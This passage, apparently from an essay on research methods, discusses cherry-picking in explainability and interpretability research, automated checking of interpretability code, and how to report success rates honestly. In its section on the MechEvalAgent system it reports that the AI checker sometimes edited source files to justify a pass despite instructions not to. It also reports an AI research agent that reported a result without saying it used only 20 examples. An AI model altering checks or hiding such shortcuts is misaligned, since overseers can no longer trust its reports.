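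An auditor with partial access lacks some details, such as the random seeds. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs on the same 500 people. In each pair, one run could change any feature of a person and the other could not change the sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run produced explanations with fewer changes on average, which made it look better than the unrestricted run by this measure. DiCE stops at the first valid explanation it finds, and a narrower search can keep it from making unnecessary changes. An auditor who expects cherry-picked explanations, such as those from the restricted runs, to be of lower quality would therefore often be wrong.

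An auditor who sees only the explanations has almost no hope of detecting cherry-picking. Finding one better explanation would prove it, but ruling it out would require checking every possible alternative. An exception is when the provider claims to use a very simple model. If the explanations imply a pattern too complicated for that model to produce, the provider's account must be false.

Much of this also applies to interpretability, where researchers make many choices between the first prompt and the final diagram. Rerunning the published code would reproduce the published graph but would show nothing about the graphs the researcher abandoned. Hinns and colleagues likewise argue that, in their own setting, reproducing a result confirms that the stated procedure can produce it, but not that the researchers disclosed everything they tried.

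Features are easier to audit than graphs because an outsider can draw a random sample from a published dictionary without having to show how the authors chose their examples. Outsiders can audit graphs by tracing their own prompts if the model is open, but for a closed model such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, they need access from its developer.

The definition itself fits interpretability papers less well. A paper that promises to show its clearest features, and does, has not cherry-picked by this definition, because its examples do rank first under the stated criterion. Readers could still greatly overestimate how clear the typical feature is. A random example will rarely rank first for clarity, but it is a better guide to how well the method works. The bank in the example also has a motive to hide something, whereas interpretability researchers may just have lost track of what they tried.

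Since detection often fails, Hinns and colleagues recommend limiting providers' choices in advance. They suggest declaring sets of seeds beforehand, combining results over several seeds, and fully disclosing settings and computing budgets. A circuit-tracing team could do the equivalent by publishing a list of prompts and intervention settings before it starts.

### Running the code as well as reading the paper

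Reviewers can catch some undisclosed choices by running a paper's code. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents MechEvalAgent, an AI system that does this for mechanistic interpretability. It uses yes-or-no checks to assess whether the claims match the evidence, whether the results can be reproduced, and whether the findings hold for a new model or new data.

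They tested it on 30 research projects. Ten were human-written code repositories with accompanying papers. AI agents produced the other 20, of which 10 replicated established work and 10 investigated open-ended questions. For comparison, a human expert assessed each project with the same checklist.

The experts found 87 failures. The system caught 67 of these and reported 51 others that the experts had not. On average, it agreed with the experts on more than 80% of checks. When Bai and colleagues removed its access to the code or its ability to run the code, agreement fell to about 45%.

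Two of the failures involve selective reporting that distorts a success rate. In one project, an AI agent reported a correlation of 0.66 for its explanation of how a model completes acronyms, without saying that it had used only the first 20 examples. MechEvalAgent used the whole dataset and got 0.72, while the human expert had noticed no problem. The shortcut happened to make the result look worse, but a reader of the report could not have known that it was based on 20 examples. In another project, a figure of +0.13 for one neuron came from a single translation task, although it should have been an average over all the tasks. The human expert caught this error, but MechEvalAgent missed it.

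More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, but this doesn't mean that 90% of interpretability papers are unreliable. AI agents produced two thirds of the projects, and a project counted as a failure if it failed a single check in any of the system's three runs.

The comparison with humans has limits too. The three experts also wrote the study, and each project had only one assessor. Some of the 51 extra failures reflect different readings of the checklist, such as whether repeated code counts as redundant, rather than errors the experts overlooked. The system also needed monitoring, because in early runs it sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, despite instructions not to.

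Running the code can reveal a hidden subset, a missing experiment or a number that doesn't match, but not a prompt that the authors tried and left out of the repository. If a team released only its ten best graphs, all ten could pass. To detect such omissions, it would be more useful for the system to draw new prompts from the stated population and apply the method to them. The checks on new data are a step in this direction.

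### Reviewing after publication

Researchers also need somewhere to publish failed cases. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) propose a public platform where researchers could post replications, negative results and partial results that don't fit in a paper, and where others could comment on them at any time. They call this continuous reviewing and intend it to complement peer review.

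Nanda's writing advice describes a dispute between two peer-reviewed studies that gave conflicting explanations of how small networks carry out the same mathematical operation. A third study found that both were partly right, but that differences in their methods had made them impossible to compare. Peer review of each paper on its own had not resolved the dispute.

The platform would have pages where researchers propose guidelines and debate them using evidence, and professional auditors could later adopt the well-supported ones. Lan and colleagues already list cherry-picking as a common pitfall, and they recommend evaluating a method on random samples or full datasets and reporting negative cases. They would also like software to track which claims depend on which results, so that a claim would automatically lose credibility if an assumption behind it proved false.

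One objection is that formal standards would restrict a young field and discourage researchers from taking part. Lan and colleagues agree that interpretability was right to begin without such standards, but think it now has enough experience to set minimal ones. They want guidelines that remain open to revision, and they warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. They cite a precedent from biology, the MIAME standard, which sets out the minimum information to report about certain gene experiments.

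The proposal is sensible but untested, because the platform has no active users yet. Its success would depend on researchers spending time on work that currently earns them little credit. Lan and colleagues hope that public profiles of people's reviews and partial contributions would help with this. Even a busy platform could not recover how many cases the original team tried if the team never recorded the number, but it could collect results from outsiders who try the method on new prompts.

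### What counting costs

Measuring a success rate mainly takes people's time. The experts in the study by Bai and colleagues spent an average of 2.2 hours on each project, and often more than three on the human-written ones. Reading attribution graphs is similarly slow. If each graph takes an hour and a half, two judges would together need 120 hours for 40 prompts and 1,200 hours for 400. The extra 1,080 hours would narrow the interval from 26 percentage points to about 8.

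The smaller sample is better for most teams. An interval of 14% to 40% is wide, but readers can infer from it that the method probably fails on most prompts, which they couldn't learn from ten successful examples. Teams can save more time by having the second judge check only a random quarter of the cases, or by having a language model do the first round of judging and checking a sample of its verdicts by hand.

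In early research, nobody may know yet what a good explanation looks like, and supporters of qualitative research argue that measuring the wrong thing too soon can mislead a field. But a team can log its attempts before it has a standard for judging them. Recording the prompt, the time spent and the reason for stopping takes about a minute per attempt. Once the team has settled on a standard, it can judge a random sample of the logged attempts. A paper that claims only that a mechanism exists can skip the judging, but the log would still show how long the search took.

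Authors could also raise a published success rate by choosing easy prompts. If reviewers came to prefer papers with high rates, teams would have a reason to avoid the hard cases where progress matters most.

Reporting a separate success rate for each type of prompt removes most of the advantage of choosing easy prompts. It also helps if someone outside the team picks the prompts, or if several teams use a shared set, although researchers may then tune their methods to that set. Authors can also raise their success rate by lowering the standard for success. The best protection against this is to publish every graph, along with whether it was counted as a success, so that others can judge a sample again.

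### A model paragraph

The invented study of 200 prompts shows how little space a full report needs. Suppose that the team drew its prompts at random and followed the procedure. It could write:

> We drew 200 prompts at random from a public set of chatbot questions and traced all of them, spending at most two hours on each. We published the prompt list and our standard for success before we began. We got a readable graph for 120 prompts. Of the other 80, error nodes blocked the main path in 50, and 30 depended on attention that our method does not explain. Two judges rated the 120 graphs independently and agreed on 102 of them (85%, κ = 0.69), and a third judge decided the rest. They rated 50 graphs as insightful, which is 25% of all prompts (95% interval 20% to 31%), and another 25 as partly insightful. We tested all 50 insightful graphs with interventions fixed in advance, and 30 passed,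 which is 15% of all prompts (11% to 21%). We chose the ten clearest of these 30 for the main text. The appendix shows 20 graphs drawn at random from all 200, of which 3 passed the test. All 200 graphs are online with the judges' ratings. These rates apply to questions of this kind and may be lower for longer or more unusual prompts.
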